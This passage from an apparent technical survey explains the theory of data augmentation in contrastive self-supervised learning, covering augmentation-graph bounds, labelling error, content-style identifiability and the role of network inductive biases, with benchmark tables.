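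$$\sum_{x,x'} \left(a_{xx'} - u_x^\top u_{x'}\right)^2$$

where $a_{xx'}$ is the normalised matrix's entry for x and x′.

By a standard theorem of linear algebra, the best vectors with k numbers come from the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Substituting $u_x = \sqrt{w_x}\, f(x)$ and expanding the square gives three terms. The first does not depend on f. The second, $-2\,w_{xx'} f(x)^\top f(x')$, sums over all pairs to an average over positive pairs, because $w_{xx'}$ is the probability of that pair. The third, $w_x w_{x'} (f(x)^\top f(x'))^2$, sums to an average over unrelated views. The last two terms make up the spectral contrastive loss.

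With enough numbers per view, the dot product $f(x)^\top f(x')$ would equal $w_{xx'}/(w_x w_{x'})$. This ratio, which van den Oord and colleagues also derived for InfoNCE, is how many times more likely two views are to occur as partners than as an unrelated pair. In the four-image example it is 2 for a view with itself, 1.5 for a recoloured view, 0.5 for a view with the same colour but the other shape, and 0 for a view that differs in both. Two numbers per view cannot reproduce all four values. The best two-number representation puts circles at (1, 0.87) and squares at (1, −0.87), so the dot product is 1.75 for any two views with the same shape and 0.25 otherwise. Its loss is −1.56, compared with −1.06 for the best representation that keeps colour instead and −1.00 for a collapsed one, with every view at the same point.

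The loss also works on photographs. After 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, a linear probe reached 92.1%, compared with 90.6% for SimCLR and 91.4% for SimSiam, a method without negatives. After 100 epochs on ImageNet with a batch of only 384 images, the probe reached 67.0%, between SimCLR's 66.5% and SimSiam's 68.1%. Oberman says it is now a standard view that different self-supervised losses, including VICReg's, recover the leading eigenvectors of the same sort of graph.

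### The bound on classification error

The bound combines two quantities. The first is α, the share of views from which even the best possible classifier would get the original image's class wrong. It is large when images from different classes often produce the same view. If the classes are shapes in the four-image example, α is 1/8, because the program changes the shape in one view out of eight.

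The other quantity measures how well the graph hangs together. The *conductance* of a group of views S is the share of its weight that leads out of the group:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{W(S,\ \text{views outside } S)}{W(S,\ \text{all views})}$$

Here W(S, T) is the total weight of the links from views in S to views in T. The conductance is 1/8 for the two circles and 3/8 for the two red images. Each way of splitting the whole graph into i groups has a highest group conductance, and $\rho_i$ is the smallest such value over all the splits. For the four images, $\rho_2$ is 1/8, from the split by shape. Any split into three groups has to leave an image in a group by itself, and half of that image's link weight goes to other images, so $\rho_3$ is 1/2. The jump from 1/8 to 1/2 shows that the graph has two clusters, not three.

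For a representation with k numbers, where k is at least twice the number of classes, HaoChen and colleagues proved that the best linear probe has an error of at most

$$\mathcal{E} \le \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2 \rfloor}^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of k. The error bound grows with the share of links that cross between classes and falls as the clusters become harder to break apart.

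The theorem does not require each class to be a single cluster. Each breed of dog can form its own cluster, and a later task can then use the breeds as classes or merge them all into "dog". It cannot split a cluster. The number of clusters should be less than k/2, so a ResNet-50 with 2,048 numbers has room for up to 1,023 clusters, barely more than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. (A more general version of the theorem allows a larger fraction of k in return for a larger constant.)

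The proof is simplest with two classes and equally common views. The best classifier's guesses for all the views form a column of zeros and ones. The classifier is wrong about a view with probability at most α, so it gives two views of the same image different labels with probability at most 2α. The column therefore changes little across the links of the graph. It can be split into a part built from the top k eigenvectors, which training has learned, and a remainder built from the rest. Patterns with small eigenvalues change a lot between linked views, so a column that changes little cannot contain much of them. The remainder has a mean square of at most $\alpha/\lambda_{k+1}$, where $\lambda_{k+1}$ is 1 minus the (k + 1)th largest eigenvalue. A linear probe can reproduce everything except the remainder. The last step uses Cheeger's inequality, a classical result about graphs, to replace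 $\lambda_{k+1}$ with the square of the conductance.

For the four images, the shape labels (1, 1, 0, 0) are half the constant pattern plus half the shape pattern, so a probe on the two learned numbers reproduces them exactly. The part of the colour labels that distinguishes red from blue lies entirely in the remainder.

Stopping before the last step gives a version with explicit constants:

$$\mathcal{E} \le \frac{4\alpha}{\lambda_{k+1}} + 8\alpha$$

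Here $\lambda_{k+1}$ measures connectivity. It is zero if the graph falls into more than k separate pieces. With α at 1% and $\lambda_{k+1}$ at 0.5, the error is at most 16%. For the four images, where α is 1/8 and $\lambda_3$ is 0.75, the formula gives 167%, which is useless, although two numbers separate the shapes perfectly. (The theory also has cases in which bounds of this kind are empty for deeper reasons.)

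These guarantees also require an impractical number of unlabelled images. The number grows like $m^6/\rho^4$, where m is the number of clusters and ρ is the conductance needed to split one of them. With 1,000 clusters, the factor $m^6$ alone is $10^{18}$, far more than the number of photographs in any collection. The guarantees require far fewer labelled images. That number depends on the number of classes and the size of the representation, not on the complexity of the encoder, which is why, according to the theory, pretraining reduces the need for labels.

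### How overlapping views join a class together

HaoChen and colleagues draw links between views. *Chaos is a Ladder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead links two images if they can produce the same view. In the paper's example, photographs of two different cars look quite different, but aggressive crops of each can show just a wheel, and the two wheels are hard to tell apart. Training pulls each car's views together, and since the cars share a view, it pulls the cars together as well.

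Without such overlap, the contrastive loss does not separate classes. If no two images share a view, a network can match every positive pair perfectly and spread the images evenly over the space while mixing the classes at random. Wang and colleagues proved that the loss is then at its minimum and accuracy is close to guessing. They conclude that learning invariance cannot fully explain classification accuracy. An untrained network built to be invariant to shifts, rotations and changes of scale would still not separate cars from pens.

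Their main results compare the contrastive loss with the loss of a simple classifier that represents each class by the average of its members:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \log\frac{M}{K} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(f(x) \mid y)} + O\!\left(M^{-1/2}\right)$$

M is the number of negatives, K is the number of classes, and the variance measures how spread out the representations of each class are. A similar expression bounds the classification loss from below. This step assumes only that both views of an image belong to its class. If links also connect all the images in each class, and the network matches positive pairs perfectly, every image in a class has the same representation. The variance is then zero, and the gap between the two losses shrinks to zero as the number of negatives grows.

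Perfect matching is a strong assumption because real networks keep some information about the augmentations. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, an extended version of this work, replaces it with weaker assumptions and relates the result to the eigenvalues of the graph.

### Why strength cuts both ways

Stronger augmentation makes views of different images more alike. The theory requires this within a class, but with even stronger augmentation, images from different classes also start to share views. Wang and colleagues simulated this with artificial classes, each a cloud of points on a sphere, where an augmentation moves a point anywhere within a distance r. They found the same rise and fall as with random crops. The learned features separated the classes at r = 0.1 but not at 0 or 1.5. In their analysis, the smallest r that connects a class falls as the number of images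 grows and rises with the number of input dimensions.

HaoChen and colleagues find a similar benefit from slightly strengthening a weak augmentation. When the augmentation adds a little random noise to the data, the conductance within clusters grows at least in proportion to the size of the noise. Because the bound divides by the square of the conductance, doubling a small amount of noise can cut the bound to a quarter if α stays the same.

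The drawback of strong augmentation is the *labelling error*, the probability that an augmentation changes the true class of an image. In the explicit bound, this error replaces α, and $\lambda_{k+1}$ represents connectivity. The table uses invented values to show how labelling error and connectivity interact.

| Augmentation | Labelling error α | Connectivity $\lambda_{k+1}$ | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|
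| Weak | 0.1% | 0.005 | 81% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 0.1 | 24% |
| Strong | 5% | 0.5 | 80% |
| Weak, with many more images | 0.1% | 0.1 | 5% |

Weak augmentation leaves the graph in loosely joined pieces, while strong augmentation joins pieces from different classes. The last row follows an idea from *Do Generated Data Always Help Contrastive Learning?* (2024), which studies training sets enlarged with images from a generative model. In that analysis, the extra images add links to the graph without changing the labelling error. Weaker augmentation is then enough to connect each class, and it causes less labelling error.

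Theory for ordinary supervised training also shows a trade-off in the strength of alterations. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. They measure strength by the furthest that any alteration can move an input. Moderate alterations give the best balance, because small ones do little to stop the model from memorising its training examples and large ones produce data unlike the original. They assume that alterations leave labels unchanged, so the harm from large alterations is in addition to any labelling error.

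Wang and colleagues also wanted to find the right strength without labels. Their measure starts with many views of each training image and asks what share of them have a view of a different image as their nearest neighbour. This share, the *confusion ratio*, is high when views overlap. Weak augmentation starts with a low ratio, which soon drops to zero while accuracy stays poor. Suitable augmentation starts with a higher ratio, and training gradually reduces it. They therefore compare the ratio before and after training:

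$$\mathrm{ARC} = \frac{1 - \mathrm{ACR}_{\text{final}}}{1 - \mathrm{ACR}_{\text{initial}}}$$

ACR is the average confusion ratio. If ACR falls from 0.6 to 0.1, ARC is (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.6) = 2.25, but if it falls from 0.1 to 0, ARC is only 1/0.9 = 1.11. When the strength of random cropping was varied on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, with both SimCLR and BYOL, ARC rose and fell largely in step with the probe's accuracy.

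A measure like this can help someone choose a crop size without label leakage, but it cannot identify the kind of augmentation that suits a task. In the four-image example, swapping the weights 3 and 1 turns a shape representation into a colour representation. The two graphs are identical apart from the names of the nodes, so any score that depends only on the graph must be the same for both. ARC worked on these datasets because random crops tend to link images in ways that suit their classes, and the main risk was cropping too hard or too gently.

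### When a crop changes the class

Wang and colleagues called it natural to assume that augmentation preserves the class. HaoChen and colleagues allowed for exceptions but expected them to be extremely rare, since augmenting photos of a husky and a Birman cat would hardly ever produce the same view. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* They show four random crops of a single photograph of a dog and label them "dog", "ship", "fog" and "blanket". A crop that misses the dog shows something else in the picture and may overlap with crops of real ships, in which case the positive pairs link dogs to ships.

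Their first theorem extends Wang and colleagues' comparison of losses to this situation. It adds a term for pairs whose two views belong to different classes, which measures how far the views outside the original image's class lie from that class's average. The term is zero when the labelling error is zero.

Chen and colleagues reduce the labelling error by simplifying each image before augmenting it, using the *singular value decomposition* (SVD). SVD writes an image as a sum of simple striped patterns, ordered from most to least important. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 such patterns. Keeping only the first q removes fine detail, which they assume is mostly unrelated to the class. If q is too small, the image loses what identifies it, and the labelling error rises again.

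The results on accuracy fit this account. They trained SimCLR with the usual augmentations and gave a probe the task of classifying the images:

| Dataset and network | No SVD (%) | Best q (%) | q = 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 68.8 | 69.9 (q = 20) | 68.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 63.2 | 64.0 (q = 25) | 60.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 38.5 | 40.1 (q = 25) | 38.1 |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 71.5 | 73.1 (q = 90) | 67.5 |

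Dropping the two least important patterns from CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2 points for each of seven other sets of augmentations.

SVD has a cost in the theory as well. It may reduce connectivity, so Chen and colleagues suggest a larger representation to compensate, together with extra generated images. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with weak augmentation:

| Training data | Spectral contrastive loss (%) | InfoNCE (%) |
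|---|---|---|
| Real images | 71.2 | 70.1 |
| Real and generated images | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| Real images with SVD (best q) | 71.7 | 71.0 |
| Real and generated images with SVD (best q) | 72.6 | 71.2 |

Their full recommendation is weak augmentation, generated images, SVD and a representation of 512 or 1,024 numbers.

The evidence for this recipe is weaker than the dog photograph suggests. The gains are one or two percentage points on networks with around 70% accuracy, while HaoChen and colleagues reached over 90% on the same dataset by training SimCLR for 800 epochs. Better-trained networks might gain less, or nothing. Choosing the best q also requires labels, because it involves comparing accuracies.

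In the theory, a larger representation can only improve connectivity, so the advice about size does not follow from it. Accuracy usually peaked when the representation had 1,024 numbers and fell at 2,048, which Chen and colleagues do not explain. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the smallest size they tried, 128, gave the highest accuracy.

The labelling error is also inferred from accuracy. A more direct test would ask people to label a sample of crops and count how often the class changes. But the definition of labelling error is awkward for some crops, because a crop showing only fog has no obvious true class.

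### Labels needed when augmentations cross classes

The bounds so far concern the best linear probe, or one that learns from labels at a slow rate. Oberman's July 2026 paper asks how quickly the error falls as labels are added. The setting is a fixed collection of unlabelled images, of which n randomly chosen ones receive labels. The augmentation graph links the images. Training finds a score for each class and each image by minimising

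$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \ell(g(x_j), y_j) + \mu\, Q(g)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on the labelled images. Q is large when strongly linked images have different scores, and μ sets how much that matters. Labels therefore spread along the links, much as in the consistency training of Xie and colleagues. The expected share of errors satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] \le \frac{C}{n} + R$$

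where R is proportional to the total weight of the links that join images of different classes. More labels shrink the first term and better augmentations shrink the second. The usual guarantee for supervised learning falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many labels halve it. In this bound they cut the first term to a quarter.

The fast rate depends on two assumptions about the data. The first is that the graph consists of pieces of roughly equal size that each contain a single class, apart from a few stray links. With q such pieces, C is proportional to q, since every piece needs a label. If some pieces are much smaller than others, a random choice of images to label tends to miss them, and the rate slows towards $\sqrt{q/n}$. The second assumption is a margin condition, which keeps correct and incorrect scores clearly apart as the collection grows.

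The guarantee covers only the unlabelled images in the fixed collection, a setting known as *transductive*. It gives no bound for new photographs, and Oberman leaves that extension as an open question.

The proof starts by removing one label and retraining. That image's score changes by at most a constant divided by μn, where the constant is larger for images with few links. The penalty Q keeps the change small by tying each image to its neighbours. An image's loss is therefore similar whether or not its label is used in training, so the training loss is a reasonable estimate of the loss on unlabelled images.

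Next, the trained scores minimise the objective, so their objective value is no higher than that of scores matching the true classes exactly. Those scores have no loss on the labels, which leaves only the penalty for links that cross between classes and a small extra term that keeps the problem well behaved. The crossing-link penalty is where R comes from. The final step converts the loss into a count of errors and chooses the best μ. Oberman takes this step, including the fast rate, from a 2007 result by Rie Johnson and Tong Zhang on learning over graphs. Oberman's contribution is to apply the result to the augmentation graph, so that the crossing links become a measure of augmentation quality.

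Read literally, the bound implies that poor augmentations put a floor under the error that more labels cannot remove. With C = 10 and R = 2%, for example, the bound is 3% at 1,000 labels and 2.1% at 10,000, and it never drops below 2%. Oberman tested this on an artificial graph of 6,000 nodes in ten equal classes, varying how often links crossed between classes. The loss that training minimises did have a floor, which rose almost exactly in proportion to the crossing weight (a correlation of 0.99). But the classification error kept falling as labels were added, and it was zero at every level of crossing once every node had a training label.

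This fits a slightly tighter form of the bound, $\frac{C}{n}(1 + R)$, in which crossing links only multiply the number of errors at a given number of labels. With the same invented numbers, this bound is 1.02% at 1,000 labels and about 0.1% at 10,000.

The difference probably arises because a few links to the wrong class lower an image's score for its true class without pushing it below the scores for other classes. This happens easily in the artificial graph, where links between classes are placed at random. Real augmentations may make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by linking every dog photographed at sea to ships. The experiment does not show whether the floor would still be absent in that case.

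Oberman also checked CIFAR-10 with a frozen SimCLR network, where both the graph method and an ordinary linear probe reached the network's full accuracy of 90.1% with about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels. This agrees with the label savings others have measured, but Oberman did not vary the augmentations, so the run doesn't test the role of R. The graph method did no better than the linear probe, which Oberman expects when the network has already trained on the augmentations that define the graph.

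One practical proposal is to estimate the crossing weight for several sets of augmentations from a small labelled sample, then keep the set with the lowest estimate. Unlike a search by probe accuracy, this does not require a training run for each candidate, but it is still a form of label leakage.

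## Do augmentations alone determine what is learned?

The bounds in the previous section depend on the images, the augmentations and the size of the representation, but not on the type of network or how it is trained. If they fully explained what is learned, different networks trained on the same images with the same augmentations would learn much the same features.

### Content and style

The theorem that comes closest to proving this is by von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They assume that every image comes from a list of underlying numbers, the *latent factors*, such as the position and hue of an object. A rendering function f turns these numbers into pixels. An augmentation never changes the part of the list they call *content* (c) and may change the rest, the *style* (s). An image and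 its altered copy are then

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

Earlier theorems of this type usually required the factors to be independent. In this one, style can depend on content. For example, arctic hares are usually white.

The encoder g produces as many numbers as there are content factors, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

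The first term pulls the two views together. H is the entropy of the outputs, and it prevents collapse because it is largest when the outputs spread evenly over the available space. Contrastive learning with InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows.

The theorem guarantees that any smooth encoder minimising this objective outputs h(c) for some invertible function h. The output therefore contains all the information about the content and none about the style.

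The proof starts from an encoder that extracts the content and spreads it evenly, which minimises both terms of the loss. Every other minimiser must do equally well on both, so it must match all pairs perfectly. Its output can therefore depend only on content, because otherwise some change of style would change the output and break a match. It must also keep all of the content, because a smooth function that gave different content values the same output would have to fold, and its outputs would concentrate at the fold instead of spreading evenly.

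The assumptions are strong, and von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss several ways in which practice departs from them:

| Assumption | Crops and colour changes in practice |
|---|---|
| Each image comes from exactly one setting of the factors | A crop can cut an object out of the picture, so different scenes can give the same view |
| The rendering function could have produced every altered copy | Colour distortion creates mixtures of colours that the original images never contain |
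| Every style factor has some chance of changing, to any value near its old one | One alteration often changes several factors together in a fixed relation |
| The factors are continuous | Object class is discrete |
| Training reaches the best possible value with unlimited data | Training uses a finite sample and can stop at a worse solution |

Simulations that met the theorem's assumptions closely matched its predictions. With five content and five style numbers, the learned output explained 98% to 100% of the variation in content. It explained only 7% of the variation in style when style and content were independent, but 80% when style depended on content, presumably because content then predicts much of the style.

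The team also rendered images of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, under a coloured spotlight and against a coloured background. They made the second view either by changing factors in the renderer, as the theorem assumes, or by applying ordinary augmentations to the pixels. They then used a classifier to identify the object from the learned representation, where guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.14. For the other factors, the table shows the share of variation that the representation explains.

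| How the views differ | Object class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer: new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Pixels: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Renderer: new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pixels: large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Pixels: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Pixels: small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

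Recolouring a teapot doesn't change its class, so class should count as content in every row. The network always learned the class with the renderer. With small crops alone, it learned the background hue perfectly and nothing about the class, which is the colour shortcut again. The same crops with colour distortion gave a perfect score on class, so the failure cannot be due to small crops often missing the object. The class was available in both cases, but the network learned it only when colour distortion removed the easier colour cue.

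### What counts as content

In this theorem, content means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. Shape is content if a program recolours and moves the circles and squares of the earlier example, but the theorem applies equally to a program that alters shape and position, which makes colour the content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues explain SimCLR's accuracy by noting that object class is a content variable under crops and colour distortion. This is true for most ImageNet photographs, but only because SimCLR's designers picked augmentations that preserve the class. The theorem takes that choice as given, and von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in choosing augmentations for safety-critical uses such as medical imaging.

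Augmentations also rarely divide the factors so neatly. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, argue that strong cropping changes some factors drastically while blur changes others moderately, with a whole range in between. They model the partner of a view with factors z as

$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-(z^+ - z)^\top \Lambda\, (z^+ - z)\right)$$

where Λ holds one number per factor. A factor with a large number barely changes between views, and one with a small number changes a lot. Content and style are the two extremes.

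They designed a contrastive loss that learns these numbers, and proved that under their assumptions it recovers all the factors, up to rotations among factors that vary equally. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the loss recovered more of the information that ordinary contrastive training loses, but linear probe accuracy fell. A method can therefore get better at recovering what produced an image while getting worse at sorting images into classes.

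### The same loss, different accuracy

The content theorem does not specify the function h. The output determines the content, but may encode it in a form too tangled for a linear probe to read. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues show how badly a linear probe can fail in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022).

Wang and colleagues analysed the case where no two images share a view. For example, with ten such photographs, five of cats and five of trucks, a network with no restrictions can send all the views of each photograph to one point and space the ten points evenly around a circle. The contrastive loss depends on where the points are, but not on which photograph sits at which point, so all 252 ways to choose the five points for the cats have the same loss. A straight line separates cats from trucks in only 10 of these arrangements, those where the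 cats occupy five neighbouring points.

Saunshi and colleagues proved a general version for N images with non-overlapping views and two equally common classes. For any representation with d numbers, there is another whose loss is no higher and whose best linear probe has an error of at least about

$$\frac{1}{2} - \sqrt{0.35\,\frac{d \log_2 N}{N}}$$

With 1.28 million images and a representation of 2,048 numbers, this error is 39%, compared with 50% for guessing. Any guarantee that uses only the augmentations, the value of the loss and the size of the representation also applies to this bad solution, so it cannot guarantee an error below 39%. The graph bound also fails, because without overlap every photograph is a separate piece of the graph, the connectivity $\lambda_{k+1}$ is zero, and the bound is infinite.

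Training can still succeed when the views of different inputs never overlap. Saunshi and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which each input is a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label depends only on the first ten. The augmentation multiplies the other 40 by a random number between 0 and 1. This weakens only the numbers that are irrelevant to the label, but it preserves their signs, so anyone can recover the original input from any view, and views of different inputs never overlap.

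| Representation | Contrastive loss | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible loss, constructed to be useful | 4.939 | 100 |
| Best possible loss, constructed to be useless | 4.939 | 50 |
| Two-layer network, Adam | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| Two-layer network, Adam with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear network | 5.134 | 99.5 |

The linear network had the highest loss of the trained networks but the best accuracy. It cannot compute the sign of a number, so it can make two views agree only by relying on the first ten numbers, which are identical in both. The other 40 have a correlation of 0.75 between views. A network with a hidden layer can approximate the sign, so it can also use these irrelevant numbers to lower the loss.

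Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points but barely changed the loss. Some of that gain comes from label leakage, because the team chose the strength of the penalty by downstream accuracy.

Karakasis and Saad make a similar point about older methods that look for correlations between two sets of measurements. A high correlation need not mean that the two sets share anything concrete, because a rich enough class of transformations can produce the correlation by itself.

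### How close real augmentations come to this

To see whether photographs behave like the artificial data, Saunshi and colleagues took the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images of one class and trained a ResNet-18 to tell which image a view came from. On new views it was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over the ten classes, with each of four sets of augmentations, including SimCLR's. They proved that if τ is the lowest error possible on this task, then

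$$\lambda_{k+1} \le \frac{2\tau}{1 - k/N}$$

With τ at 0.5% and many more images than dimensions in the representation, the connectivity is at most about 0.01. The explicit form of the graph bound would then allow an error as high as 41%, even if only 0.1% of views had the wrong class.

This is good but inconclusive evidence that views overlap much less than the theory needs. The graph of HaoChen and colleagues covers every photograph that could exist, and picking a view's source from 5,000 photographs is far easier than picking it from all of them.

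A second experiment removed the overlap by overwriting 16 pixels of every view with a code computed from the original image. People hardly notice the change, but it gives all views of an image the same unique mark. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a far lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy on the ten classes was close to chance. The ResNet was about as accurate as without the code. The augmentations were identical, so the difference came from the networks. A likely reason is that a ResNet applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, which makes it poorly suited to reading a code from fixed pixels.

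In a third experiment, the team kept SimCLR's usual augmentations but subtracted from each representation the average of its class before computing the loss. This discouraged the network from storing anything that separates classes. A slightly modified ResNet still reached a low loss, but its probe accuracy was poor. So solutions with low loss and poor probe accuracy exist for the standard augmentations too, but ordinary training does not reach them.

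Architecture also mattered for text. Models were trained contrastively on news articles, with views made by randomly dropping 30% of the words, and then tested on sorting the articles into four topics. A model that averages word vectors got about 90% right. A transformer reached a much lower contrastive loss but failed at the task. When each view was one half of the article, the word-averaging model still did well, but the transformer and a recurrent network failed. Both recovered once the whole article could also serve as a view. Saunshi and colleagues find this surprising, because adding the unaltered text makes views of different articles less likely to overlap.

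### Destroying the label can help

Most of the theory so far treats an augmentation that changes the class as a mistake. Tian and colleagues made this a rule that each view should keep all the information the image contains about the label. In *Feature Dropout* (2022), Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues argue that the rule is wrong for models that must serve many tasks.

They first note that hue shifts are standard, although telling bird species apart can depend on colour. Repeated brightness shifts turn any image completely black or white, so a network truly invariant to them would have to treat all images alike. Researchers could get invariance to colour by converting every image to grey, but they avoid this because colour is often useful.

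The experiments used a *viewmaker*, a second network that learns to alter the images. It adds a limited amount of distortion to each view and is trained to maximize the contrastive loss, while the encoder is trained to minimize it. The viewmaker gets no information about which alterations preserve the labels. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs with a shape, digit or letter drawn on top, so each had one label for the photograph and another for the overlay.

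The viewmaker learned to attack the overlays. It added pixels to digits until they were hard to read, drew squares around shapes and put letter-like marks over letters. When the team altered images 1,200 times and measured how recognisable the overlay was, the results fell into two groups, one with the overlay intact and one with it destroyed. A linear probe then tested each label:

| Images | Photograph: viewmaker (%) | Photograph: SimCLR's set (%) | Overlay: viewmaker (%) | Overlay: SimCLR's set (%) |
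|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 84.5 | 86.2 | – | – |
| With shapes | 79.8 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| With digits | 69.3 | 58.8 | 94.3 | 86.7 |
| With letters | 71.9 | 74.8 | 96.9 | 94.1 |

The views that often destroyed the digit gave better representations of both the digit and the photograph than the views that always left the digit readable. Recordings of spoken digits over background noise gave a similar result. When both sounds were present, the viewmaker reached 60.8% on the digits and 97.0% on the noise. The better of two expert-designed sets of audio augmentations, chosen separately for each task, reached 53.6% on the digits and 47.2% on the noise. However, SimCLR's augmentations did better than the viewmaker on plain photographs and on photographs with letters.

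This happens because InfoNCE pushes the encoder to bring a positive pair together with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of picking the right partner. If the digit alone gives p = 0.99, the push is 0.01, which is too weak to teach the network much about the photograph. If the views lose their digits half the time, and p falls to 0.33 in those cases, the average push rises to 0.34 and the network is driven to learn other features that the views share.

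Tamkin and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear network whose inputs contain several separate features. Adding noise to one feature makes the network learn each of the others better in the next training step. This holds if the noisy feature is already partly learned, the others are not yet learned well and the weights are small. In their simulations, adding noise to the dominant features partway through training helped the network learn the weak features faster, with little harm to the dominant ones.

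The result also conflicts with the content theorem, which treats a digit that sometimes disappears as style that an ideal encoder should discard. The augmentation graph gives a more graded answer. Suppose every image shows a circle or a square, and each view independently loses its shape half the time. If a view shows a circle, its partner shows a circle half the time and nothing otherwise. The function that assigns +1 to circles, −1 to squares and 0 to blanks therefore has an eigenvalue of 0.5, and a large enough representation will include it. But half of all views are blank, so even the best classifier misclassifies a quarter of views. This puts α at 25% and makes the bound on the error useless, although a probe could read the shape from any unaltered image.

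Chen and colleagues found that reducing labelling error helps, even with weak augmentation. This is compatible with the viewmaker results. Chen and colleagues measured one task, and a crop of a dog photograph that looks like a ship leads the model to represent dogs and real ships as similar. Making a digit unreadable removes evidence of its class without suggesting another, and it helps mainly when the model would otherwise fail to learn a second feature. The viewmaker experiments cover only four artificial datasets, and nobody has shown how often easy features keep models from learning useful ones in ordinary photographs.

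### Is contrastive training almost supervised?

Luthra and colleagues' result seems to make augmentations even less important. They give an inequality showing that removing same-class images from the negatives barely changes the loss when there are many classes. The inequality would hold even if the two views were identical copies. Augmentations matter only through the positive pairs, which are the same in the losses with and without those negatives.

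They also worked out what the version with labels learns at its optimum, assuming the network can place each image anywhere. All views of all images in a class land on one point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. A single label per class is then enough to classify the training images perfectly. The version without labels cannot do this, because its loss does not depend on which images share a class.

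The accuracies show how much the small difference in loss can hide. The team trained a SimCLR network with each loss and a linear probe with 100 labels per class:

| Dataset | Largest possible gap between the losses | Accuracy without labels (%) | Accuracy with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.60 | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.07 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.07 | 72.9 | 81.3 |

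Going from 10 to 100 classes cuts the largest possible gap between the losses to about an eighth of its size, but the gap in accuracy stays at 8 to 12 points. Luthra and colleagues acknowledge that two losses can be close in value without leading to similar representations, as the example of ten photographs on a circle also shows.

Their measurements suggest how a probe can work on a representation whose classes are not tightly clustered. For telling two classes apart, the spread of each class along the line between their centres matters most, and spread in other directions matters less as the number of labels grows. Training without labels reduced the spread along that line about tenfold, but the overall spread only modestly. Their bound on the probe's error uses both quantities but is still loose. For two classes with 500 labels each, the bound is just under 45%, while guessing gives an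 error of 50%.

### How much is due to the augmentations?

No experiment separates the contributions of augmentations, network, optimiser and data to what is learned, and their shares would depend on the setting. With SimCLR's full set of augmentations on CIFAR-10, the ResNet, vision transformer and MLP-Mixer tested by Saunshi and colleagues behaved similarly. Their behaviour diverged when the team removed random cropping and then flipping. Strong augmentations reduce the influence of the network's inductive biases, which would explain why the choice of augmentations looks so decisive in most published comparisons.

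The images also matter. Tamkin and colleagues found that drawing digits on photographs cut accuracy on the photographs from 86.2% to 58.8%, with the same network and the same SimCLR augmentations. An augmentation that works on one set of images can fail on another that contains an easier cue.

Later theory has started to account for the network. *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) responds to Saunshi and colleagues by analysing networks of limited capacity. Such a network recovers the groupings of the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. The analysis also allows the representation to have far fewer dimensions than the data have clusters, which the earlier graph bound did not.

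*The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for recovering latent factors. When the positive pairs do not vary enough to determine the factors, more data does not help, and only restrictions built into the network can single out the right solution. In that case, the augmentations narrow the possible representations, and the network and its training determine which one is learned.

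## Which tasks suffer from a chosen invariance, and can the loss be avoided?

Most of the accuracies so far measure object recognition, the task people had in mind when they chose the usual augmentations. Other tasks can need information that these augmentations remove. Recolouring the eight circles and squares made it impossible to sort them by colour, and *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured a similar loss on photographs.

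They trained a ResNet-50 with MoCo on about 125,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, once with the usual augmentations and once with random rotations of 90, 180 or 270 degrees added. They then trained two linear probes on each frozen network, one to classify the object in an upright photograph and the other to predict which of four orientations a photograph was in. Random guessing on the orientation task gives 25% accuracy.

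| Pretraining | Which way up (%) | Object class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo with rotation, a separate angle for each view | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| MoCo with rotation, the same angle for both views | 45.5 | 78.1 |
| LooC (their method) with rotation | 65.2 | 80.2 |
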